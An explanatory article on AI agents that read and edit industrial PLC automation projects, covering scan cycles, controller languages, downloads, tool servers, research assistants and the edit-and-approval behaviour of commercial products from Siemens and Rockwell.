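# AI agents that edit industrial controller projects: how they work, how to check them and what they should be allowed to change

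## What is an automation project, and how does a program reach a controller?

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. General Motors asked for such a device in 1968 to replace cabinets of hard-wired relays, and PLCs now run assembly lines, conveyors, presses and packaging machines. Engineers write the program on an ordinary computer, in an engineering tool such as Siemens TIA Portal or Rockwell FactoryTalk Design Studio. The tool stores the program in an automation project, the complete set of files for a machine or plant: control programs, variables, operator screens, and settings for hardware, networks and drives. Makers of these tools now sell AI agents that read a whole project and edit it. The damage a wrong edit can do depends on how the parts of the project are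 connected and how the edit reaches the machine.

### The scan cycle

A PLC works in passes called scans. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 controllers, divides each scan into three steps. The controller copies the state of the inputs into a memory area called the process image, runs the program against that copy, and then transfers the results from the process image to the output modules, which switch the real devices. A button pressed halfway through a scan therefore affects the program only from the next scan.

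Take a conveyor motor with three inputs. `Start` and `Stop` are TRUE while someone presses the button, and `Overload` is TRUE when a protective relay has detected that the motor draws too much current. In Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal, the program needs six lines:

```
IF Start THEN
    Motor := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Stop OR Overload THEN
    Motor := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

In scan 1 the operator presses the start button, and `Motor` becomes TRUE. By scan 2 the operator has released the button. Neither condition holds, so the program assigns nothing, `Motor` keeps its value from scan 1, and the belt keeps running. In scan 3 the overload relay has tripped and the operator is pressing the start button again. The upper lines set `Motor` to TRUE, then the lower lines set it back to FALSE. Only the final value goes to the output module, so the motor stops.

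Now swap the two IF statements, so that the start condition comes last.

| Scan | Start | Stop | Overload | Motor before the scan | Motor after, stop condition last | Motor after, start condition last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| 2 | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| 3 | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

Both versions compile, and they behave the same until somebody holds the start button during a fault. The version with the start condition last then keeps the motor running, unless the overload relay also cuts the motor circuit itself. Even in the better version, the belt restarts at once if the relay resets while somebody is still holding the start button, and a reader can't tell from the six lines whether that is intended.

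Memory between scans matters as much as order. An engineer can write the same logic in one line, `Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND NOT Overload;`, where the second `Motor` is its value from the previous scan. Without `OR Motor`, the belt would run only while someone holds the start button.

Scans are short, but their length varies. In an example from Siemens, the cycle time varies between 7 and 12 milliseconds because loops, branches and interrupting tasks lengthen some passes. If a pass exceeds the default limit of 150 milliseconds, the controller calls a special error block, or stops if the project doesn't contain one. A badly written loop can therefore halt a machine even if it has no syntax errors. In the later edition of the manual, Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2018), the controller writes outputs at the start of the following cycle, which delays their effect slightly.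 For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives a reaction time of 12 milliseconds at best, 20 typically and 26 at worst. An input pulse that starts and ends between two readings does not appear in the process image.

### The languages

IEC 61131-3 is the international standard for PLC languages. Its current, fourth edition (IEC, 2025) specifies one textual language, Structured Text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also specifies sequential function chart, a set of elements for organising a program into steps. The previous edition (IEC, 2013) also listed Instruction List, a second textual language, which is why older literature counts five languages.

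The conveyor program looks different in each language. A ladder diagram imitates a relay circuit. Contacts for `Start` and `Motor` are connected in parallel, followed in series by inverted contacts for `Stop` and `Overload`, and a coil named `Motor` ends the rung. A function block diagram feeds the output of an OR box into an AND box. A sequential function chart shows two steps, "stopped" and "running", and the conditions for passing from one to the other.

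Zhang and de Sousa (2025) report in *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* that engineers prefer the graphical forms because these correspond more closely to the physical process. Language models work on text, though, and the standard defines a formal text version of sequential function chart but not of ladder. Zhang and de Sousa therefore had to rewrite their ladder programs as equivalent text expressions before a model could convert them. Research on AI-written control code has concentrated on Structured Text for this reason, but a maintenance electrician may not be working in that language.

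### What else a project holds

Engineers divide control code into program blocks (the standard's term is program organization units). A function block keeps the values of its own variables between calls, while a function starts afresh each time. If the conveyor lines were moved into a function with `Motor` as a local variable, `Motor` would lose the stored value that kept the belt running. *TIA Portal Basics*, a university course from FH Aachen, explains that TIA Portal adds organization blocks, which link the user's program to the controller's operating system. Some of these run on a timer or a hardware signal and interrupt the main program, so an edit to one block can conflict with another block that interrupts it.

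Control code is only one part of an automation project. Siemens' *WinCC Unified* (2024), a beginner's manual for the company's screen software, covers adding a controller and an operator device, setting up the hardware and the connection between the two, and creating tags, alarms, screens and user accounts. A tag is a named variable, often tied to a physical input or output. The operator device is a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen through which people watch and command the machine. Data flows through the HMI in both directions, so an edit to a screen can change what the machine does. Siemens' *Updating the tag value in runtime* (2025) lists a change in the PLC, an operator's entry in a field and a script as ways for a tag to get a new value.

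Tags link these parts. Suppose a second conveyor feeds the one in the example, and the line `Feeder := FeederRequest AND Motor;` stops the second conveyor from piling goods onto a stationary belt. Engineers call such a blocking condition an interlock. The tag `Motor` also lights a lamp on the operator's screen. If an engineer renames the tag `Conveyor1_Run`, a good engineering tool updates every reference inside the project. If the tool changes only the declaration, the compiler rejects the interlock line, so the engineer can see the error.

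References that no compiler checks cause more trouble, for example those in a separate screen package or in a script that assembles tag names from pieces of text. In *The Tag Editor*, Inductive Automation's training video for its Ignition screen software, the instructor renames a tag, and the display that used it shows "Tag Not Found". In *Intelligently Rename Tags*, a user called abaker described broken links after renaming as one of the biggest problems he had with the software. The interlock can fail with less warning if somebody later creates a new tag with the old name `Motor` for a different drive, because a leftover interlock line then compiles again but monitors the wrong machine.

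An automation project leaves out some of what an engineer needs to know. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a small demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave the model the list of inputs and outputs, the table of variable names and the existing programs, but they also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, and that the belt ran to the right.

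### From an edit to a running machine

An edit changes only files on the engineer's computer. When the engineer then compiles the project, the tool checks the syntax and translates the blocks into code for the particular controller. A successful compile means the code is well formed, but the conveyor's IF statements could still be in the wrong order.

Many engineering tools can then run the compiled program on a simulated controller, such as Siemens' PLCSIM, where the engineer sets inputs by hand and watches the outputs. A later section covers how much such a test can prove.

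Transferring a program to the real controller is called downloading. Schneider Electric's preconditions for a download include an application free of compilation errors and a connection path set to the correct controller. Setting the path needs care in a plant where a dozen similar controllers share one network. Siemens's TIA Portal automatically compiles the project if it hasn't been compiled, then shows a preview of the actions the download requires. The controller must stop if the download includes the hardware configuration or if the engineer has changed entries in the text lists, but Siemens notes that program blocks alone can be downloaded without a stop.

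CODESYS, a company whose engineering tool many controller makers use, describes two ways of loading a change. According to its *Command: Download*, a full download stops the running program and resets all variables to their initial values, except those the programmer has marked as persistent. An online change transfers only the modified parts, and CODESYS's *Performing an Online Change* states that the program keeps running. If the conveyor belt is moving when the change is loaded, a full download leaves `Motor` FALSE and the belt stopped until someone presses the start button, whereas an online change leaves `Motor` TRUE and the belt moving under the new logic.

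Online changes are popular because stopping production costs money, but they carry risks. The machine keeps its state, so start-up routines do not run. CODESYS's *Command: Online Change* gives the example of homing, in which an axis finds its reference position, and warns that new code may damage the plant or injure or kill people. Some edits force a full download instead, such as changing the task configuration, changing a device's parameters (by default), or turning a switch-on timer into a switch-off timer under the same variable name. A variable can be added online, but this may send the operator's screen back to its start page. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the edited text alone how much an edit will affect the plant.

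Commissioning is the last stage. Engineers check each wire against its tag, move every drive slowly, adjust timers and speeds, and then run real product. They write much of the final program at this stage, making small changes on a laptop next to the machine.

For this reason, the offline project, meaning the files in the engineering tool, can easily come to differ from the program in the controller. For example, a technician may fix a fault from a laptop and never copy the fix back to the server. TIA Portal can compare the two versions, mark the objects that differ and upload blocks from the controller into the project. Packt's *Uploading from a PLC*, a textbook chapter, describes how the programmer must then decide what happens to two different blocks with the same name. Schneider Electric's controllers can hold a third version, because an online change does not automatically enter the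 boot application, the copy that the controller loads when it starts. Schneider Electric's *Online Change* explains that the next restart restores the old program unless the engineer ticks an option. An AI agent that reads the offline project may therefore reason correctly about a program that the machine is not running.

### Standard and safety programs

The stop button in the example is part of normal operation. An emergency stop, a light curtain or a guard-door switch performs a safety function, which is one whose failure can injure people. Engineers build safety functions under functional-safety standards, with a separate safety program or dedicated safety hardware. Engineering tools keep the safety program separate from the normal control program. On Phoenix Contact's controllers, for instance, an operator screen can include exchange variables but not safety-related variables, according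 to PLCnext's *HMI Tags Created From Controller Variables*.

The separation has limits, because a download to a standard controller can briefly interrupt the connections of a safety controller below it. CODESYS notes that safety devices may respond by going into their safe state, which stops the machine even though nobody has changed the safety program.

### Who does the work

Traditionally, three parties share these steps. The machine builder designs the machine, writes its program and tests it in the workshop before delivery. A system integrator connects machines from several builders into a line, writes the code and screens that coordinate them, and commissions the line on site. The plant's own engineers then maintain it for years or decades, replace parts that are no longer sold, and adapt the program to new products. In small firms one person may do all of this, and the division of work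 varies by contract. But the person who edits a program often didn't write it, and may never have met the person who did. Part of the appeal of an AI agent is that it can read ten-year-old code that nobody at the plant wrote.

### Model, tool call and agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, including program code, to predict which text comes next. It answers a request by producing text piece by piece. On its own, it has no access to a project, a compiler or a controller.

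A tool call is structured output from the model that names a function and the values to pass to it, for example "compile" and the name of a block. Other software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. That software can also refuse the call or ask a person before running it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with such tools. It works towards a goal, choosing each tool call based on the results so far, until it reports that the task is complete or something outside it ends the run.

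The assistant that Kersting and Benndorf built has four levels of tool access, which follow the path of a change: advice in text, code in the chat window, compilation, and deployment to the PLC. The engineer triggers compilation and deployment by hand, so the model never chooses those steps. By the definition above, the system is closer to an assistant with tools than to a full agent, although its developers use both terms. They have shown it working on one demonstration plant with one manufacturer's controllers and have yet to evaluate it quantitatively.

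## How does a project-aware agent work, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

A chatbot and a project-aware agent can run on the same language model. The chatbot works only from the text an engineer types or pastes, and its answer stays in the chat window until somebody copies it. The agent has tools to read and change the automation project, and it can run the compiler to check its changes.

### One request, two systems

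Consider a hypothetical project that already contains the conveyor from the previous section. An earlier engineer has moved its start and stop logic into a function block called `FB_Conveyor`, with the inputs `Start`, `Stop`, `Overload` and `Release` and the output `Run`. The belt can run only while `Release` is TRUE. A program called `Line` calls the block once, under the name `Conveyor1`. The current engineer wants to "add a second conveyor interlocked with the first".

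With a chatbot, the engineer describes the task and pastes one line from the project, `Lamp1 := Conveyor1.Run;`, which lights a lamp while the first belt runs. The chatbot might return this:

```
IF Conveyor2_Start AND Conveyor1.Run THEN
    Conveyor2_Motor := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Conveyor2_Stop OR Conveyor2_Overload THEN
    Conveyor2_Motor := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The names that begin with `Conveyor2_` are guesses. The compiler rejects them, so the engineer notices and replaces them with the plant's own names. The weak interlock is harder to spot. The code checks the first belt only while somebody is pressing the second belt's start button, so if the first belt trips a minute later, the second keeps running and piles goods against it. The answer also repeats logic that `FB_Conveyor` already contains, so a later correction to the block won't apply to the second belt. A strong model may well write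 a better interlock, and an engineer who pastes the whole block into the chat will probably get a better answer. Either way, the project doesn't change until the engineer edits it.

An agent could handle the same request as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tools return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the contents of the project | `FB_Conveyor`, the program `Line`, a tag table, an operator screen |
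| 2 | Reads `FB_Conveyor` and `Line` | The block's inputs and outputs, and the naming pattern `PB_Start1`, `PB_Stop1`, `OL1` |
| 3 | Lists the input and output channels | Three free inputs and one free output |
| 4 | Writes a plan: new tags, a second call of the block, a lamp on the screen | Nothing, because the plan is only text |
| 5 | Adds tags, assigns them to channels and edits `Line` | A confirmation of each edit |
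| 6 | Compiles the project | An error: `OL2` is undeclared, with the line number |
| 7 | Adds the missing tag, assigns its channel and compiles again | No errors |
| 8 | Adds the lamp to the screen | A confirmation |

The new lines in `Line` would then be:

```
Conveyor2(Start := PB_Start2, Stop := PB_Stop2,
          Overload := OL2, Release := Conveyor1.Run);
Motor2 := Conveyor2.Run;
```

This code is shorter than the chatbot's, follows the plant's naming and stops the second belt whenever the first one stops. But it is correct only if the second conveyor feeds the first. If the goods travel the other way, the first belt has to stop when the second one does, and the interlock belongs in the call of `Conveyor1`. Both versions compile, the request doesn't specify the direction, and the project may not either. Similarly, in step 3 the agent can see which channels are free but not which terminals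 the electrician will use.

### Grounding the model in the project

According to *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025), general models can write valid IEC 61131-3 code, but they need help with this work because they lack information about a manufacturer's own function blocks and the code of a particular project. Small peculiarities of a tool can also cause failures. In Mitsubishi Electric's GX Works3, for example, engineers declare variables in a separate editor for labels (Mitsubishi's word for tags), and the tool rejects a program that declares them in the code.

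Grounding means supplying the model with the project's declarations, interfaces and conventions before it writes code. The agent in the illustration did this by opening objects one after another, much as an engineer would. This gave it the exact current text, but an agent that works this way has to work out which objects to open.

Another method is to search by similarity. Software splits documents into short passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the text the model receives. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

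The assistant that Kersting and colleagues built for GX Works3 searches three collections: definitions of function blocks, rules from the manuals, and examples with project-specific patterns. Similarity search had trouble distinguishing instructions whose short descriptions in the manual are nearly the same, such as `ZPUSH` and `ZPUSHP`. The final P means that the instruction reacts to a rising edge, the moment when its condition changes from FALSE to TRUE. To help the search distinguish such variants, the developers used a language model to write fuller descriptions that explain each suffix.

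They then gave 100 programming requests to each of several configurations and counted how many of the resulting programs compiled. With retrieval, 87% of GPT-5's programs compiled, against 56% without it. For the older GPT-4.1, it was 73% against 38%. A small local model without extra training hardly benefited, at 25% with retrieval and 23% without, which suggests that a model must be fairly capable to use what the search finds. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval because, at least for GPT-4.1, the configuration with retrieval also had detailed rules and a sample program, while the one without had only a minimal prompt. The figures cover only compilation, and the documents were mostly about the manufacturer's product, not about any one plant.

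### Fraunhofer's plant-aware assistant

Kersting and Benndorf, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, extended this system in October 2026 with a fourth collection that holds only plant data. When setting up a project, the engineer supplies:

- the I/O list, with the name, address, data type and description of every input and output
- the complete label table, including internal variables and signals that pass between programs
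- the rack layout, with the type of processor and any special modules
- the programs and function blocks that already run on the plant.

The plant data has its own retriever, so thousands of passages from manuals don't crowd out the results when the agent searches for a sensor name. But the retriever searches a copy of the data, so if a technician later renames a label, a search can return the old name until someone supplies the updated table.

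The demonstration plant is the disc-sorting machine from the previous section. It releases chrome, red and black metal discs onto a belt, and a separate actuator can put inserts into them. A pneumatic cylinder pushes the chrome and red discs into their boxes, and the black ones fall into the last box. In the exchange that Kersting and Benndorf published, an engineer asks whether blue discs are available. The assistant answers that they aren't, because the plant data contains no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them. The engineer then orders a sequence of five discs, some with inserts. The assistant writes a program that compiles and uses the plant's real labels, such as `BLACK_MAG_FUELLSTAND` for the fill level of the black magazine, which a chatbot without the label table would have had to guess.

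As described earlier, the I/O list and labels were not enough, and engineers still had to explain the physical layout. One of the missing facts was the direction of travel, which the conveyor interlock also depends on. An agent can see from a label table that `Conveyor1` and `Conveyor2` exist, and a careful engineer may have added a comment such as "feeds conveyor 1", but the format doesn't require one. A few sentences supply the missing facts for a machine that sorts discs, but nobody has shown how much explanation a paint shop or a bottling line would need, or who would keep it up to date.

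Kersting and Benndorf report that agents in their setting often wrote correct code only when they knew the plant's real set-up. This is plausible, but so far it is an observation by the system's developers. They plan to compare plant-specific with generic context on the same set of tasks but have not yet done so. They present the published exchange as the intended pattern of use, so one can't tell from it how often the assistant gets such requests right.

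### SemaPLC and the scope of an edit

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that reads the project before each task. It retrieves the project structure, finds the parts relevant to the request, and collects from them the declarations of variables and types, the inputs and outputs of existing function blocks, and the conventions for starting and building the program. The developers also wrote a rules file and a wiki for the agent, with control patterns and known compiler pitfalls.

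The agent has to reuse the names and interfaces it found, and it edits only the requested logic instead of regenerating the project. If the compiler reports an unknown name, the agent looks for the right one among the existing declarations. In the conveyor example, the agent would add a second call of `FB_Conveyor` and leave the block itself unchanged, because even a small edit to the block would also change the first conveyor, which was not part of the request.

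Confining the edit keeps the number of changed lines small, which makes them easier to review. But a new line that writes to a shared tag can still alter what an untouched program does. Tu and colleagues also tested the system on 65 relatively tidy project tasks, each of which supplied the interfaces, the library and an empty place for the new code. Maintenance work on an old machine more often means changing existing logic.

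An agent can perform worse when it reads more of the project. *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, a CODESYS white paper about connecting language models to the company's engineering tool, recommends giving the model a small, precise selection for each task, because a model that receives too much starts to imitate irrelevant patterns. An agent therefore has to choose what to read, and it can miss a block that the task depends on.

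### The engineering interface

An agent can read or edit a project only if software outside the engineering tool can access it. Many of these tools store projects in their own formats, which a language model can't open like text files. An engineering interface solves this by letting an outside program send the tool the same kinds of commands an engineer gives with the mouse.

Siemens' version, TIA Portal Openness, predates the current agents. The slides in Siemens' *TIA Portal* (2018) show a program that starts TIA Portal, opens a project, adds a controller by its order number and compiles it, with about one line of code for each step. Openness can also export blocks as XML, a text format for structured data, and import them again. According to Siemens' manual, the Windows user who runs the program must belong to a group named "Siemens TIA Openness".

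An exported ladder diagram is still hard to search because the XML describes boxes and wires. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026) describes one way to prepare it for agents. A program exports the whole TIA Portal project and separates it into tags, data blocks and logic blocks. It then splits every block into networks (such as the rungs of a ladder diagram), and each network into its variables, its elements and the wires between them. It stores the result in a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the links between them, where software can follow a call from one block to the next. The extraction uses no language model, so the same project always produces the same graph.

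The interface also limits what an agent can do and can introduce errors. Siemens' *Readme* for version 20 of Openness warns that importing a block can, in certain situations, lose attributes such as start values. An agent that exports a block, corrects one line and imports it again might therefore reset a value it didn't edit. Someone who compares only the code would not see the difference. The *Readme* also states that Openness can read an online device's attributes but can't write them.

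Siemens is also making more of the project available as ordinary text. The German trade site CAD NEWS reports in *Kontinuierlicher Zugriff auf neue Software* that the text-based "source documents" of TIA Portal V21.1 now include the hardware configuration. AI systems and version-control systems such as Git can process these files. People can also compare two versions in a tool that shows them side by side and marks every changed line.

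### Tool servers

A model produces text and an engineering interface accepts commands, so something has to connect them. Until recently, each manufacturer built its own connection for each model. Most of the newer systems instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic. According to the official MCP site, the protocol has three parts. The host is the application in which the engineer talks to the model, the client is a connector inside that application, and the server is a separate program that provides data and tools, here those of the engineering software.

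The server first sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the values that the tool expects. The model picks a tool on the basis of these descriptions and writes a call. In simplified form, the call that reads the program `Line` could look like this:

```
{ "name": "get_structured_text_content",
  "arguments": { "path": "Application/Line" } }
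```

The client passes the call to the server, which carries it out in the engineering tool. What the model can do therefore depends on which tools someone has listed.

The tool in this example comes from the CODESYS server. CODESYS's *MCP Tools and Resources* divides the server's tools into those that only read and those that make permanent changes. Reading tools show the project tree, search the code for a pattern or return the documentation of a library function. Writing tools replace text, create or delete objects and assign variables to I/O channels. Many of these tools contain engineering rules. The renaming tool, for instance, updates every reference to an object, and if it can't update one of them, it doesn't rename the object. The model only has to choose the new name, and ordinary software updates the references, where a mistake could break an interlock. The tool can't update a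 screen package outside the project, so the broken links described in the previous section can still occur there.

Third parties can also write the server for an engineering tool. *TiaCommander*, for example, works through Openness and offers 19 tools with 230 actions, from reading blocks to deployment. A plant can therefore have an agent in TIA Portal that Siemens didn't build.

The tool-call section of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a separate instruction for each call. It adds that a human should always be able to deny a call. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking. Whether an agent stops for approval depends on the product and its settings.

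### Plan, act, observe, repair

The CODESYS white paper gives an example of the agent's loop. An engineer asks for a function block that switches an output on below one threshold and off above another, and wants the main program to call it. The model looks through the project and its libraries, creates the block, adds the call and checks for errors. It corrects whatever the compiler reports and checks again until the project compiles cleanly and satisfies the configured coding rules.

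The model needs error messages that identify what to fix, such as "OL2 is undeclared in line 14" rather than "compilation failed". MCP distinguishes malformed requests from tools that ran and failed. When a tool fails, the specification recommends passing the error message to the model so that it can correct its input and try again.

An agent's tools also have to report their results accurately. The release notes for version 1.1 of the CODESYS server describe a bug in the tool that replaces text. When an edit should have deleted part of a block, the tool reported success but deleted nothing. An agent that received this message would have kept working as if the code were gone. CODESYS has fixed the bug, and the tool now returns a message that points to the proper deletion tool. Misleading tools are a problem for human programmers too, but a person looking at the screen would have a fair chance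 of noticing that the code was still there.

Compilers often print a dozen errors because of a single missing declaration. Tu and colleagues' agent therefore deals with the earliest error and recompiles before it changes anything else, so that one fault doesn't lead to a rewrite. SemaPLC can also load a test copy of the program into a running controller environment, force its inputs and record its outputs, which lets the agent react to wrong behaviour as well as compiler errors.

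Developers limit an agent's attempts because a failing agent could otherwise continue indefinitely, and each attempt costs money and moves the code further from what the engineer last saw. The assistant by Kersting and colleagues stops after three attempts to compile. SemaPLC allows two repairs for each kind of check, within an overall budget, and the agent can't reset the count by editing the code. When the limits run out, the system reports the task as incomplete and lists the failed checks. Software outside the model decides whether the work is finished, as a later section explains.

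Even with such limits, the agent takes many steps. On the project tasks, SemaPLC sent an average of 34 requests to the model per task, with averages from 16 to 60 across the seven language models it used. Agents4PLC, an earlier research system without the same tools, needed about seven. Much of the increase comes from testing. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing the code without any checks took about 9 requests per task. Adding a specification review and compilation raised this to 26, and adding tests on running code raised it to 48. An engineer who watched every step would spend more time on an agent that checks its work more thoroughly.

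### Consequences for oversight

An agent can change many parts of a project at once, so a reviewer has to check more than the program code. With a chatbot, the engineer enters every line into the project. In the conveyor example, a one-sentence request led to changes in a program, the tag table, the channel assignments and an operator screen. Each of these appears in a different editor, so a reviewer who opens only `Line` would miss a tag assigned to the wrong channel. An agent can also gain access to more of the project after a plant starts using it. CODESYS's white paper describes a server, first released in April 2026, that could write only Structured Text, but the company's later list of tools also includes device settings and commands that act on a connected controller.

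An agent's edits also stay in the project, whereas a chatbot's bad answer disappears when the engineer closes the window. CODESYS warns that its writing tools take effect immediately and that the current generation of its software has only limited ways to undo changes. The company strongly recommends version control, which keeps earlier states of the project and shows which changes came from the AI. Without it, a faulty line can remain in the project until somebody else downloads it to the controller weeks later for an unrelated reason. The next agent that reads the project may also copy the line, treating it as a local convention.

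People also look at an agent's work less often, because a chatbot stops after every answer, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone reads the result. CODESYS's white paper is not entirely consistent about how much its software does unattended today. In one place it describes a cycle of writing, checking and correcting that runs automatically while the engineer observes, and in another it states that the software can't yet carry out several steps without confirmation of each one. The plan is for the engineer to review the result instead of confirming each step. Siemens (2026) already advertises its Eigen Engineering Agent as planning, executing and validating engineering tasks from end to end. The CODESYS server logs every tool call with its parameters, which helps engineers reconstruct what happened if they have time to read the log.

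Grounding an agent in the project also changes which errors remain. A chatbot's invented names are easy to see, and they remind the engineer that the model lacks information about the plant. An agent that has read the project uses the right names and blocks, so its code looks like a colleague's and its mistakes are harder to spot. In internal trials, CODESYS found that models sometimes guessed the parameters of a library block instead of looking them up. If the data types happened to match, the code compiled but didn't behave as the library's author intended.

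Tu and colleagues describe such a mistake in a task based on a coking refinery. The specification called for a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. Agents4PLC wrote code that compiled, but its second assignment overwrote the first when both conditions held, the same kind of ordering error as the swapped IF statements in the previous section. SemaPLC's first attempt also compiled and kept the existing block's interface, but it passed one fixed value for both cases. When the system forced a low flow in a test, the output was 2,500 instead of 500, and the agent corrected the code.

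A test could find that mistake because the specification gave both numbers. In the conveyor example, however, the engineer's request doesn't say which way the goods travel. If the agent assumes the wrong direction and bases its test on the same assumption, the test will pass.

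## What can the commercial agents change, and where do they wait for approval?

The commercial agents can change almost every part of an automation project, from control programs to drive and network settings. Their makers describe these abilities at length but publish less about approval. Rockwell Automation documents a specific point where its agent waits for the engineer. Siemens writes that its agent hands over finished work for review, but does not make clear in its launch release or product page whether the edits are already in the project by then.

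### Siemens: from pasted code to direct edits

Siemens began in 2024 with a chat assistant for TIA Portal. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, an article on a website for automation engineers, describes it as a desktop program. It reached the local project through Openness, the engineering interface described earlier, and sent the engineer's questions to a language model that the customer had set up in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The copilot could create a project or the skeleton of a block, and it could edit screen objects in bulk. Control code appeared in the copilot's window, and the engineer in effect approved it by pasting it into TIA Portal, then adapted, compiled and downloaded it.

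The next version relied less on pasting. At the SPS automation fair in November 2025, Siemens (2025) showed a beta that automatically generated and modified project elements from plain-language instructions. Siemens also took over running the model and, according to its page for the preview version, provides the AI services and cloud infrastructure itself. Each licence allowed 600 chat requests a month, or about 30 per working day.

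Siemens made the product generally available under its present name, Eigen Engineering Agent, on 20 April 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). In June, the company added the ability to import electrical design files and generate whole projects (Stroh, 2026, *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions*). Both functions are included in the normal subscription.

### What Eigen can change

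On its product page, Siemens lists these kinds of work:

- **Programs:** Eigen writes and adapts code in ladder diagram and in SCL, Siemens' name for Structured Text. It also generates tests, fixes compile errors and changes the properties of many objects at once.
- **Operator screens:** It writes scripts, links screen elements to tags and converts scripts from older screen software.
- **Drives:** It sets up drives, motors and encoders, and reads and writes the parameters of single-axis drives.
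- **Hardware and networks:** It adds devices from a spreadsheet and configures PROFINET, the industrial network that connects them to the controller.

Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* adds that the agent can also delete and rename devices, and that newer releases support function block diagrams.

The drive settings need at least as much attention as the code. A torque limit sets how hard a motor can push, and a compiler can't check whether the limit is right for a particular machine. If an engineer imports a spreadsheet with a wrong column, the agent can apply the mistake to every drive on the line. Bulk changes to programs carry a similar risk.

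Eigen can also check code against a style guide, which is useful because large customers impose their own programming rules. A Siemens speaker told Tech Briefs that engineers working for the automotive industry have to send their code back to the car manufacturer to comply with its guidelines.

Eigen can now read the XML and AML files that electrical engineers export from their separate design program. These files show which terminals the electrician will use, information the agent lacked in the conveyor example. Eigen adds the devices to the TIA Portal project, configures the connections and creates the tags. Stroh reports that it also detects inconsistencies and "resolves or flags them". A reviewer will want to know which ones the agent resolved on its own, because the drawing may be out of date.

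For a new machine, an engineer can describe the stations, the devices and their behaviour in plain language. Siemens claims in *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* that Eigen turns this description into a complete project within minutes, while experienced teams spend days on the same preparation. The project follows the Siemens Automation Framework, the company's recommended structure for TIA Portal projects. Nothing on an existing machine can break at this stage, but the reviewer needs to read the whole project because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

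### When do Eigen's edits enter the project?

Siemens states in the launch release that Eigen validates all its outputs before presenting them to the engineer. It divides a task into steps, carries them out, evaluates the result against the project's requirements and repeats the work until the result is ready for review. According to a post in the Siemens Xcelerator Community, Eigen also checks against the project's standards.

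Siemens doesn't define "validates" in the release. The word could refer to a successful compile, a test on a simulated controller or a second reading by the same language model, and these differ greatly in what they can detect. Siemens also doesn't say where the new code is during this process. Eigen might keep a draft outside the project and insert it once the engineer accepts it, or it might write into the open project, compile there and show the engineer the result. In the second case, closing the chat would leave the edits in place, and a colleague who shares the project could download them before anyone reviewed them.

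An engineer can check whether the agent edits a project before approval by using the free one-month trial on a copy, requesting a harmless change and inspecting the copy before accepting anything. The launch release and the product page don't cover undoing a change or downloading to a controller either. Siemens publishes separate installation and configuration documentation, which a buyer should check for all three points before using the agent on an important project.

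Some users set an approval point in the prompt. For a test, Antomatix built a small conveyor project with the faulty line `Run := Start AND Stop;` instead of `Run := Start AND NOT Stop;`, so the motor would run only while somebody pressed both buttons. The tester told Eigen only that the motor wouldn't start, and asked it to find the cause without changing anything yet. He planned to allow the correction after seeing the diagnosis. This is a sensible way to work, but the model can misread or ignore the instruction unless the software also blocks the writing tools.

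Antomatix also reports a warning from Siemens that it can't guarantee AI-generated PLC code is completely correct in syntax and meaning, so engineers must check it. But in its launch release, Siemens promises "immediately usable outputs", even on undocumented systems, and work that meets industrial standards for correctness and safety. The warning is the better guide for engineers because it makes clear that they have to find the mistakes.

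Eigen is a cloud service that connects the local TIA Portal to Siemens' servers, so the parts of a project that the model needs leave the engineer's computer. Siemens assures customers of privacy and sovereignty over the data it processes, according to JC's *Siemens lança no Brasil o Eigen Engineering Agent, inteligência artificial agêntica* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper report. The agent works with recent updates of TIA Portal V19 and V20, and with V21. A plant with an older project would first have to upgrade it, and the upgrade itself would need testing.

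### Rockwell: project access and plans

Rockwell offers two AI functions in FactoryTalk Design Studio, its cloud-based engineering tool. The Copilot handles individual requests in a chat panel, and the AI Agent plans and builds larger pieces of work.

According to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, a page of the product manual, the Copilot can only answer questions from the help texts until somebody enables Project Access, a setting that requires the "Core" licence. It can then search the project and create programs, routines and Add-On Instructions, which are Rockwell's reusable blocks. It writes both ladder diagram and Structured Text. It can also rename the tags in a routine and assign a program to a controller within the project. It can explain safety-related code and device settings but not modify them.

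The manual page describes no confirmation for individual edits, so users seem to give their approval mainly by enabling Project Access. They can type "Undo that last change" to reverse an edit. Rockwell suggests giving the Copilot several commands at once, but the page doesn't explain whether an undo then reverses the whole series or only the final command.

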